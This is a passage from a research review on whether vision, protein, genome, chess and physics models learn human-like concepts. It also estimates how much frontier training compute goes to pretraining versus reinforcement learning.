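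Language models' directions also partly worked in the label-trained vision models. The researchers fitted a rotation on some classes and used it to carry a language model's direction for a different class into a vision model. This raised the odds of that class about twentyfold compared with other classes. On a logarithmic scale, the effect was only 23% as large as that of the vision model's own direction, and two thirds of it also applied to closely related classes. The sorting of images into classes still began with language, since the class numbers follow WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. The paper calls the vision models text-free because they receive only these numbers and never the class names.

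### Words inside the pictures

Vision models trained without labels, such as DINO, can still be exposed to written language, because photographs show street signs, packaging, maps and book covers. These models receive the words only as patterns of pixels. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* tests whether they still learn how the words' meanings relate.

The researchers printed 1,481 words and names, and 80 invented words, on the same 96 photographs in varied fonts. For each printed word, they made a control picture with a scrambled patch of the same size in the same place. To isolate the model's response to the word, they took the difference between its vectors for the two pictures and averaged it over all backgrounds. The main tests measure which words lie closest together. In the table, "capitals" is the percentage of countries whose capital is among the ten nearest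 words, and "synonyms" is the percentage of words that have a word of similar meaning among their ten nearest. "Nouns" is the percentage of a noun's ten nearest nouns that belong to its category, such as animals or food.

| Model | Capitals | Synonyms | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | 60.0 | 10.0 | 30.8 |
| DINOv3-H | 60.0 | 6.0 | 26.9 |
| DINOv3-L | 11.7 | 1.3 | 22.3 |
| Web-DINO-1B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.7 |
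| DINOv2-G | 0.0 | 1.3 | 18.1 |
| CLIP-B | 55.0 | 20.0 | 29.7 |
| Untrained network | 1.7 | 0.7 | 18.3 |

The two largest DINOv3 models connected Germany with Berlin about as reliably as a small CLIP model did. The two names aren't spelled similarly enough to explain this, and the direction from country to capital was also similar across countries. The models' vectors for printed class names also resembled their vectors for photographs of those things, without any fitted map between the two. Web-DINO-1B, one of the models Fan and colleagues trained without captions, did no better than an untrained network on any of these measures, and its nearest words to "germany" were "hungary", "guyana" and "generous".

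Spelling still has more influence than meaning in the successful models. For a word such as "torch", the test included both a synonym, "flashlight", and a word that differs by one letter, "touch". In DINOv3-7B, the similarly spelled word was among the ten nearest neighbors in 62% of cases, and the synonym in 10%. The two successes are also not independent, because the smaller DINOv3 models were trained to imitate the 7B model.

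DINO could learn such relations because it is trained to match crops of the same image. If one crop of a map shows "Germany" and another shows "Berlin", the model can lower its loss by representing the two words alike, and the same would work for two car brands on one street. Language models also learn from words that occur together, but they receive the words as text rather than pixels. The finding therefore shows that a model can learn relations between words without captions, but it doesn't show that the relations come from anything other than human language.

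In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested whether models connect a written word with pictures of the thing it names. They compared CLIP with two image-only models, each with about 1 billion parameters and trained on largely the same web images. These were a DINO model from the Web-DINO series and a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in missing parts of a picture. For each of 143 kinds of object, they used 50 photographs and a set of pictures of the printed name. They trained a linear probe to tell the kinds apart using either the photographs or the pictures of names, then tested it on the other set.

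All three models recognized objects and could tell the printed names apart, but only CLIP connected the objects with their names, and only in the last tenth of its layers. In the DINO model, the probe's transfer between photographs and names stayed near chance at every depth. A stricter test compared each photograph with its own name and with a similarly spelled one, such as "horse" and "house". Over CLIP's last layers, the photographs became increasingly more similar to the right name than to the wrong one, while in DINO they remained almost equally similar to both.

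CLIP had an unusual advantage in learning to connect objects with their printed names. According to work that Karki and colleagues cite, about half of CLIP's training images contain writing, and most of their captions repeat it. So when a picture showed a horse and the printed word "horse", CLIP usually received the word in the caption too. DINO received the same picture without the caption, so it could learn the connection only from pictures that showed both the animal and its name.

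Size appears to make up for some of this. Going from 300 million to 2 billion parameters mainly improved how well the DINO models captured letters and word length. A 7-billion-parameter version, which was also trained on more images, did show some transfer between names and photographs. Training on images with more writing gave a smaller improvement. But a model's own size doesn't explain everything. In the study of word meanings, DINOv3-H connected countries with their capitals as often as the 7B model did, although it is much closer in size to Web-DINO-1B, which failed. Its advantage may come from being trained to imitate the 7B model.

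These results help interpret the finding that the largest Web-DINO models matched CLIP at answering questions about pictures. The Web-DINO models answered through a language model, which had learned from captions what their vectors represented. To do well, a vision model had to preserve the difference between a horse and a house, but it didn't have to place the horse near its name or group animals as people do. Web-DINO therefore shows that images can supply the information people need without captions, but not that the model has the same concepts.

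### What people choose before training starts

Even without captions, photographers influence which objects a vision model learns to distinguish. Someone who photographs a mug usually centers it and makes it fill a good part of the frame. Most crops of that photograph then contain some of the mug, and DINO learns to give them similar representations. If a camera instead pointed in a random direction in the same kitchen, one crop might show half the mug and another a cupboard door. The crops would mainly have the kitchen in common, so training on them would do less to make the model represent the mug as a distinct object.

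People then select among the photographs. They did this for DINOv3 by posting on Instagram and for Web-DINO by searching for words. So all the DINO models in the comparisons above learned only from images that people had selected. Karki and colleagues cite two studies in which the way people curated the images affected which differences a self-supervised model learned to ignore.

The choice of test items adds to the problem. The 161 classes in the J-space study come from a list of English nouns, and Wikipedia's pictures show things that somebody considered worth an article. Koepke and colleagues remark that broad agreement between vision and language models is to be expected when their internet data overlap. A vision model and a language model both trained on the web learn about the same subjects, even if the vision model is never given any text.

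The shared-world explanation could still be right. Human selection of images could determine which things a model sees often enough to tell apart, but foxes and wolves look alike whether or not people photograph them. The DINOv3 team's trial gives this idea some support. Selecting the images helped much more with species than with household objects, and even the unselected Instagram pictures gave about 70% accuracy on both. However, those tests measured whether a classifier could recover human categories, not whether the model grouped the pictures that way by itself.

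### A collection that nobody chose

A fair test would need images that no person had framed, filtered or labeled. The researchers would set cameras at random positions and directions, record continuously, and keep every frame or a random sample, including blurred and empty ones. They would cover or remove all writing. They would avoid comparing the images with collections such as ImageNet, because that would reintroduce human categories.

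A camera worn on someone's head all day would be easier to arrange and would remove some of the human framing. Nobody chooses the individual frames, but people still turn toward what interests them and hold objects in front of their faces. A camera on a robot that moves at random would remove more of the framing. Both would still film rooms that people had furnished and organized, with the mugs in one cupboard and the tools in another.

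The comparison would need three models with the same architecture, trained on the same number of images: one on the unselected footage, one on photographs that people had posted, and one on a set selected with named categories. If the shared-world explanation is right, the first model's agreement with language models should approach that of the other two as all three receive more data. If people's choices of images are responsible, a gap should remain. The test items would need to include things without common names, and the measures would need to cover both broad neighborhoods and fine distinctions, with the agreement between two vision models as a reference.

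Each existing experiment changes only one of the ways people influence the training images. The DINOv3 trial compared selected with unselected pictures, but people had taken and posted all of them. The studies by Fan and colleagues and by Karki and colleagues removed the captions but kept images that had been found using words. The experiments with written words compared models that had seen different amounts of text, but every model had seen some. None of the experiments changed how the photographs were framed, the influence that matters most for a model that learns by comparing crops.

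Removing all human influence from the training data would also remove many of the concepts in question. Training a model on footage from forest cameras could test whether it separates foxes from deer without help, but the footage would contain no mugs. Even an unselected record of the world contains human categories if it includes objects people made, because people built those objects to fit the categories.

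## What concepts form in models of proteins, genomes and board games?

Models trained on protein or DNA sequences are a more direct test of the language explanation than vision models are. Evolution produced proteins and genomes long before anyone named their parts, while people make objects such as mugs to fit human categories. Board games are a mixed case, because people invented chess but AlphaZero learned to play it without training on human games. Sequence models and game-playing models both form many concepts that people have, along with others that match no existing label and are much harder to interpret.

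### Protein features that biologists have named

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta, learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Some of these predictions depend on distant parts of the chain. For example, two amino acids called cysteines can form a bond that holds the folded protein together, so a cysteine in one place makes another more likely elsewhere.

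Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2 that has six layers and represents each amino acid with 320 numbers. For each layer, an autoencoder converted those numbers into 10,240 features. Using 50,000 proteins, Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 kinds of label from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database that marks parts of proteins, such as binding sites.

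A label either applies to an amino acid or doesn't, so Simon and Zou treated a feature as active wherever it exceeded a threshold. They then scored each pair of feature and label by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the label. Recall is normally the share of labeled positions where the feature is active, but this penalizes features that are more specific than the label. One feature was active at just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a functional section of a protein that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore gave a feature credit for a whole domain if it was active anywhere inside it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. The change is reasonable, since the feature reliably identifies these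 domains, but it also means that a feature can match a label while being active at only a few of the labeled positions.

A feature matched a label if its F1 score was above 0.5 on both halves of the proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label, and the features of a single layer covered up to 143 of the 433 labels. At most 46 of ESM-2's individual neurons per layer matched a label, covering 15 labels. Simon and Zou repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Hundreds of its features responded to particular amino acids, but none matched a more complex biological label. The matches in the real model must therefore come from what ESM-2 learned.

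The number of matching features overstates the number of shared concepts, because several features often match one label. Three features for kinases, a large family of enzymes, responded to slightly different parts of the binding site. Three other features matched the label for one type of barrel-shaped protein, but only one was specific to that type (F1 of 0.998), while the other two also responded to other barrels.

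These matches are strong evidence that language isn't the complete explanation for human-like concepts. They fit the shared-world explanation, but biologists define many motifs by comparing sequences and looking for parts that evolution has preserved. ESM-2 learns from the same preserved patterns, and Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mainly store those patterns instead of learning the physics of folding. The model and the biologists may therefore agree partly because they used similar data in a similar way. The comparison also doesn't test how much the matches depend on which proteins people chose to sequence.

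Human labels can also influence a protein model after its initial training. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes an autoencoder for a model that researchers fine-tuned to predict how well small antibodies withstand heat. The autoencoder never received the temperature labels used in fine-tuning, but according to the study, its features aren't independent of them.

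### Protein features without a label

Even in the best layer, only about a quarter of the features matched a Swiss-Prot label, and fewer than 20% did across layers. At least two thirds of the labels had no matching feature in any given layer.

Simon and Zou used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe what 1,200 of the features respond to. For each feature, Claude received the database entries of about 40 proteins, along with where and how strongly each protein activated the feature, and wrote a description. It then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72.

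The quality of a description was only weakly correlated with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot label (r = 0.11). One of the features without a label responded to the hexapeptide beta helix, a folding pattern that biologists already know but Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. This suggests that many unmatched features represent something people can describe. However, Claude predicted only a feature's highest activity in each new protein, not where it occurred, and could use the protein's database entry, so knowing the protein's family may often have been enough. Simon and Zou also left out features that were strongly active in too few proteins, and some of those may be the hardest to describe.

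Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature was active at a single position in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and the remaining protein also contains the motif, according to another database, InterPro. InterPro also confirmed a missing label for a family of protein-cutting enzymes. A third feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but Simon and Zou say this needs further validation.

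A match, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the feature. The same caution applies to attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different positions. In one protein model, up to 63% of the strongest attention weights connected amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of models for interpreting genetic variants, warns that this doesn't prove the model relies on the folded structure for its predictions.

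Simon and Zou tested whether ESM-2 uses its features by changing them directly. In collagen, every third amino acid is a glycine, and three features in ESM-2 are active on this pattern. They gave the model a short sequence with a glycine and a hidden position three places later. Increasing the three features at the glycine alone made the model more likely to predict another glycine at the hidden position. Features for glycine in general changed only the prediction at their own position. The model evidently uses the repeating pattern, but Simon and Zou chose collagen because its effect is easy to measure, so the result may not apply to more complex features.

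### A virus feature in a genome model

Evo 2 learns to predict the next base, or letter, in a DNA sequence. Its developers reported a sparse autoencoder feature, number 19746, associated with prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into the DNA of bacteria and similar organisms. A DNA sequence has no label marking the viral part, so a model can only detect it from the bases.

*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature on other genomes. In some, it was active only in the viral regions, but in others it had noisy background activity or responded to regions unrelated to prophages. After clustering to clean up the signal, the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier trained on Evo 2's representations scored 0.680.

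The feature is clearly related to prophages, but "prophage" may not be an accurate name for it. It might respond to something, such as a certain kind of gene, that is found in many but not all prophages and also in some other regions of the genome.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network receives the current position and the seven before it. It produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the game's outcome. A search then uses the network to explore possible continuations, which gives an improved set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays against itself using this search, and training minimizes

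−Σ π log p,

plus a term that brings v closer to the actual results.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human concepts in the network. Many of the concepts, such as king safety, mobility and threats, came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation of positions was written by people. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 main blocks and at many points in training.

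Many of the concepts were easy to read from the trained network. Accuracy for Stockfish's overall evaluation began to rise substantially after 16,000 of the million training steps and leveled off at 128,000. After 64,000 steps, R² for this evaluation exceeded 0.75 at the tenth block. Many other concepts became easier to read from about 32,000 steps. The concepts developed similarly in a second training run.

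Human concepts can also describe how AlphaZero's evaluation of positions changed during training. When McGrath and colleagues predicted that evaluation from those concepts, the number and value of the pieces mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later. However, AlphaZero's choice of openings did not develop in the same order as human players' choices did historically.

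The network also represents some consequences of moves before any search. A probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy rose from block to block. Threats in general were easiest to detect in the early blocks and harder in later ones, which suggests that the network uses them as an intermediate step.

Some concepts, mostly ones about pawns, were difficult or impossible to read. This may be partly because each probe could use only a few activations, which makes it hard to pick up information spread across the board. Other errors reflected a difference between the programs. In the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated White's advantage, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such captures, because its search handles them.

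AlphaZero trained on positions it created itself, so neither human language nor people's choice of data explains why it learned king safety. The rules of chess are a more likely cause. A player who loses the king loses the game, so any strong player has to assess threats to it. This supports the shared-world explanation, though people designed the world in this case. The probes tested only for human concepts, so their success doesn't show how much of the network's knowledge those concepts cover.

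### Chess concepts that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, ran the experiment with grandmasters that Hewitt and colleagues describe. To find concepts that people don't have, they started from positions where two late versions of the program preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse alternatives and looked for a direction v that separates them:

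minimize Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation vector at step t of the better line, and z⁻ₜ is the vector for a worse one. The solution is a direction that represents something more present in the better line, and minimizing the sum keeps that direction simple. As a check, Schut and colleagues also extracted directions for known strategic themes. Strengthening one of these could improve AlphaZero's moves in puzzles on that theme, so the network uses such directions.

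Less than 2% of the candidate concepts passed two filters, one for whether they could be taught and one for novelty. For the first, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then chose better moves in new ones. They used a version that agreed with the final one on less than 20% of the concept's positions before this training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the second, they recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if its direction was easier to reconstruct from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

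A concept passes the novelty test if the sampled human games rarely produce the corresponding activations, but a player might know an idea and seldom use it. The grandmasters' descriptions of some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural" are therefore useful additional evidence.

Each of the four grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of puzzles.

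| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 1 |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But the study had no control group that studied unrelated puzzles, and the final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

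A grandmaster apparently learned one concept that combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreats it. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but here the weakness later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile, which is unusual. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

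Another concept, which favors control of space over winning back lost pieces, was harder. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because it seemed to let the opponent keep an extra pawn.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant in a position. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, and may apply them where they don't help. On this account, many of AlphaZero's new concepts are unusual combinations of familiar ones. If so, Hewitt and colleagues' word for them, "alien", is probably too strong.

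### Laws or shortcuts that predict equally well

A model can predict well without the concepts people would use for the same task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. The model predicted the next positions with an R² above 0.9999. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

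To test whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers trained it further to predict forces, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered the correct law every time.

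Vafa and colleagues also tested models of the board game Othello, trained on lists of moves to predict the next one. Unlike AlphaZero, these models never receive the board, so they have to infer it from the moves. The researchers gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model further on a few labeled examples. A model that relies on the board position should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board, and usually different answers for games that lead to different boards.

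The transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.703 for treating equal boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer without this training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves therefore had not given the trained transformer a general tendency to use the board. With training, the other types of network got better at treating equal boards alike but worse at telling different boards apart.

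One reason is that different boards can allow the same legal moves. All the models were more likely to confuse such boards than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of moves. The model had learned enough distinctions for its task, but not for everything a person does with the board.

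The failure with planets depends partly on how the model receives its data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) note that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own vector. These vectors start out random, so the model has to learn which bins are next to each other. In the released model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, which makes it hard to calculate distances. In small trials with a simpler motion, when the number of bins doubled, the model needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

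Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from accumulating. The model then learned to fit ellipses, which Johannes Kepler had found to be the shape of planetary orbits before Newton explained why. When they also restricted the model to the most recent positions, it represented forces instead.

The amount of history matters because Newton's law needs very little of it. For short time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

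rₜ₊₁ = 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM (rₜ / |rₜ|³) Δt²,

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and GM is the strength of the sun's gravity. Suppose that GM is 1, Δt is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The formula then gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. With a long history, a model can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

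This complicates the shared-world explanation. Both models learn from the same planets, and both arrive at concepts that people have used. But whether a model learns Kepler's concept or Newton's also depends on its designers' choices, such as how much of the past it can use.

### Agreement among models of molecules and materials

Models of matter offer a broader test because many teams have built them with different inputs. Some learn from the three-dimensional positions of atoms and predict energies and forces, while others learn from protein sequences or text-like codes for molecules. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the representations of 59 models, including a few general language models.

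Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. Huh and colleagues reported a similar pattern for vision and language. Models given molecular codes also had representations similar to those of models given atomic positions, and this similarity was stronger than that between vision and language models. For small molecules, however, the code contains most of the relevant information about the structure, so the two inputs have more in common than a photograph and its caption.

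Training data had a large effect on how closely the models agreed. On familiar materials, two models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than two models with the same design but different data. Many of the models learned from energies calculated with an approximate form of quantum mechanics, so their agreement may reflect that theory as well as the materials themselves.

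Models can also form similar representations when they perform poorly. On large molecules unlike their training data, nearly all the models performed poorly but represented nearly the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that they all missed features that matter for these molecules. Accurate models don't always have similar representations, either. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was unlike those of the other strong models. None of these comparisons measured whether the shared representation resembles the concepts that chemists use.

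### Four readings of an unmatched feature

A feature without a human label could be a discovery, a gap in the annotations, an artefact of the autoencoder, or a concept that people can't easily understand. The results so far include a possible example of each.

| Reading | Evidence that would support it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An experiment confirms something new that the feature predicts | Proposed binding sites in bacterial enzymes, still unconfirmed |
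| Gap in the annotations | Another database or an expert already has the concept | The Nudix box missing from one Swiss-Prot entry |
| Artefact | The feature disappears with a different autoencoder, and changing it has no consistent effect | A feature that merely splits another one in two |
| Hard to grasp | The model uses the feature, but experts can't predict it even after studying examples | The AlphaZero concept about space that a grandmaster didn't learn |

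It makes sense to first rule out that the feature is an artefact, because the other readings assume that it reflects something in the model. Researchers choose the number of features and how many can be active at once. For an autoencoder on Evo 2, *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* tried 31 combinations of these settings, with 2,048 to 32,768 features. Researchers also choose the loss. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* added a term that rewards similar activity at nearby positions in a protein, because biological motifs often span several neighboring positions. This may produce more useful features, but it also builds a human expectation into them.

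A feature is less likely to be an artefact if it reappears in a second autoencoder, as about half of CLIP's features did. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders per layer, but used them to select the best one and didn't report how many features the autoencoders shared. Their control with shuffled weights provides little evidence about any individual unmatched feature.

Gaps in the annotations probably account for many of the unmatched protein features. Simon and Zou had to leave out labels that were rare in their sample, so a feature for a rare motif could not match even if Swiss-Prot contained the right label. Many features are also more specific than any label. The success of Claude's descriptions also suggests that the annotations have gaps, though a stricter test would have biologists predict the exact positions where a feature is active.

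There is less evidence for discoveries. If a feature marks a suspected binding site, researchers can change the amino acids there and test whether the protein still binds. They should also change similar amino acids elsewhere in the protein, since many changes damage a protein wherever they occur. Finding the same pattern in more sequences wouldn't be enough, because a common pattern may not have the proposed function.

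The claim that people can't grasp a concept is the hardest to establish, because they may fail to learn it only because it was taught poorly. The grandmaster who didn't learn AlphaZero's concept about space had studied just four examples. A better test would give several experts many more examples, compare them with experts who practiced on unrelated positions, and ask them to predict both where the concept applies and which move to play. Even if they all failed, they might still learn the concept from a different explanation.

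## How much of frontier training still consists of predicting human text?

A growing part of language models' training is reinforcement learning, in which they learn from their own attempts at tasks such as programming, much as AlphaZero learned chess from its own games. According to one outside estimate, pretraining uses less than a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power. Human text may have lost much less influence than that suggests, because pretraining gives a model far more to learn from than reinforcement learning does for the same amount of computation.

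### Compute at the largest developers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) that post-training this one model had taken more compute than pretraining its base model. Cursor had scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold from Composer 1, which used the same base. If almost all of the post-training was reinforcement learning, then Composer 1's reinforcement learning had used at least about a twentieth as much compute as pretraining. The balance between the two therefore changed greatly within months.

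According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. The additional training probably includes more prediction of text and code, because Composer 2, built on the same Kimi model, went through continued pretraining before reinforcement learning. Cursor trains its models for programming, where many results can be checked automatically, so its figures may not be typical of general models.

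*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a set of slides for a November talk, includes estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI, combined, divide their compute. Pretraining falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. Pretraining's share of the compute used for these two kinds of training falls from 93% to 11%. SemiAnalysis made these estimates from outside the companies, and the latest quarters are the least certain.

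The percentages cover all the compute the two companies use, not the training of any one model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about 10% of it on the final training runs of released models. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The companies used the rest to run experiments, generate synthetic data, and train models they never released. A company that tests many reinforcement learning methods on one base model can therefore use a large share of its compute for post-training even if its released models were trained mostly on text.

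Reusing a base model has a similar effect. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o. Suppose pretraining a base takes 10 units of compute, and each of three successive models adds 10 units of post-training to its own copy. The company does no more pretraining after the base is finished, but pretraining still accounts for half of the compute behind each model. SemiAnalysis adds that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pretraining runs.

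Pretraining compute can also grow while its share of the total falls. Pretraining's share shrank by a factor of 9.6 in these estimates, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025 alone. If the combined percentages hold for OpenAI, it now uses more compute for pretraining than it did in early 2024.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's total of 62% for pretraining and post-training, but it can't confirm the split between the two.

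### The opposite balance in MiMo-V2.6-Pro

Xiaomi reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. We can estimate the cost of pretraining from the model's size and the amount of data. For each token, the model uses only 42 billion of its 1.02 trillion parameters. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the corrections to the weights takes about four more. For N active parameters and D tokens, the total is

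C ≈ 6ND = 6 × (42 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with the formula

cost = C / (peak speed × utilization × 3600) × price per chip-hour.

The estimate uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for an Nvidia H800 chip. If the chips run at 30% of that speed and cost $2 an hour, pretraining takes about 7.1 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Reinforcement learning then makes up 16% of the combined cost.

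The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu consider utilizations of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, pretraining would cost from $9 million to $42 million, and the share of reinforcement learning would go from 22% down to 6%. Xiaomi may also have used different chips or paid different prices. The formula leaves out the extra cost of attention over long texts. The comparison leaves out experiments, a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, and mid-training, which comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning and focuses on multi-step tasks.

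Reinforcement learning's share is probably smaller when measured in operations instead of dollars, because a model generates its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. At 10% utilization, which is within the ranges Denain and Wu consider for reinforcement learning, $2.6 million buys about 4.6 × 10²³ operations, or 6% of the total.

| Case | What the shares cover | Pretraining | Later training |
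|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Training of one model | Less than half | More than half |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | Training of one model | 15% | 85%, including additional training |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, late 2026 (SemiAnalysis, shown by Lambert) | All compute | 7% | 55% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (estimate above) | Cost of pretraining and reinforcement learning | 84% | 16% |

Xiaomi has a reason to spend more on reinforcement learning, because MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a programming test, rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6 as spending increased.

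### How much a model can learn from each attempt

The amount of compute used in training doesn't measure how much that training influences the model. In each step of MiMo's reinforcement learning, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, for a total of 25,088 attempts and about 3 billion tokens. Pretraining on that many tokens would correct the model once per token, while reinforcement learning provides little more than one score per attempt.

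The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares the information in a token with the information in a pass-or-fail score. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. Identifying one token among 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once a model knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain, and once it has learned to use the context, about 3 remain. A pass-or-fail score carries at most 1 bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time, and 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time.

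The table applies this reasoning to attempts of different lengths. The first, second and last rows use Ord's figures, and the MiMo row uses Xiaomi's.

| Training | Tokens per target or score | Bits per token | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, most of the run | 1 | About 3 | |
| Reasoning tasks around 2025 | 10,000 | At most 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | About 128,000 | At most 0.000008 | 380,000 times |
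| Tasks that take people over an hour | 1,000,000 | At most 0.000001 | 3,000,000 times |

The difference per dollar is probably even larger, because much of the compute in reinforcement learning doesn't update the model. In Xiaomi's run, generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, grading them for 12.7%, and training on the results for 43.5%. Lambert adds that attempts at software engineering tasks take a median of 93 minutes in Microsoft's training, and that OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. If Anthropic and OpenAI had Xiaomi's split, about 24% of their compute would go to updating models in post-training, not 55%.

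Ord suspects that the main consequence is a loss of breadth. DeepMind trained programs to superhuman skill at individual Atari games, but learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, teaches a model about fashion and the Ming dynasty even when its developers mostly care about code. This breadth matters for human-like concepts because training a model to pass unit tests doesn't reward it for telling a mug from a cup.

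### Objections to counting bits

Ord raises several objections to his own argument. His numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less. The bits also differ in value. Much of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, while a single bit can indicate whether an entire program works.

Developers can also use scores that carry more information than pass or fail. Xiaomi's graders, for example, compare the 16 attempts at a task with each other. A complete ranking of 16 attempts carries at most log₂(16!) ≈ 44 bits, or 2.8 bits per attempt. That is nearly three times the limit for a pass-or-fail score, but it makes little difference to a gap of several hundred thousand.

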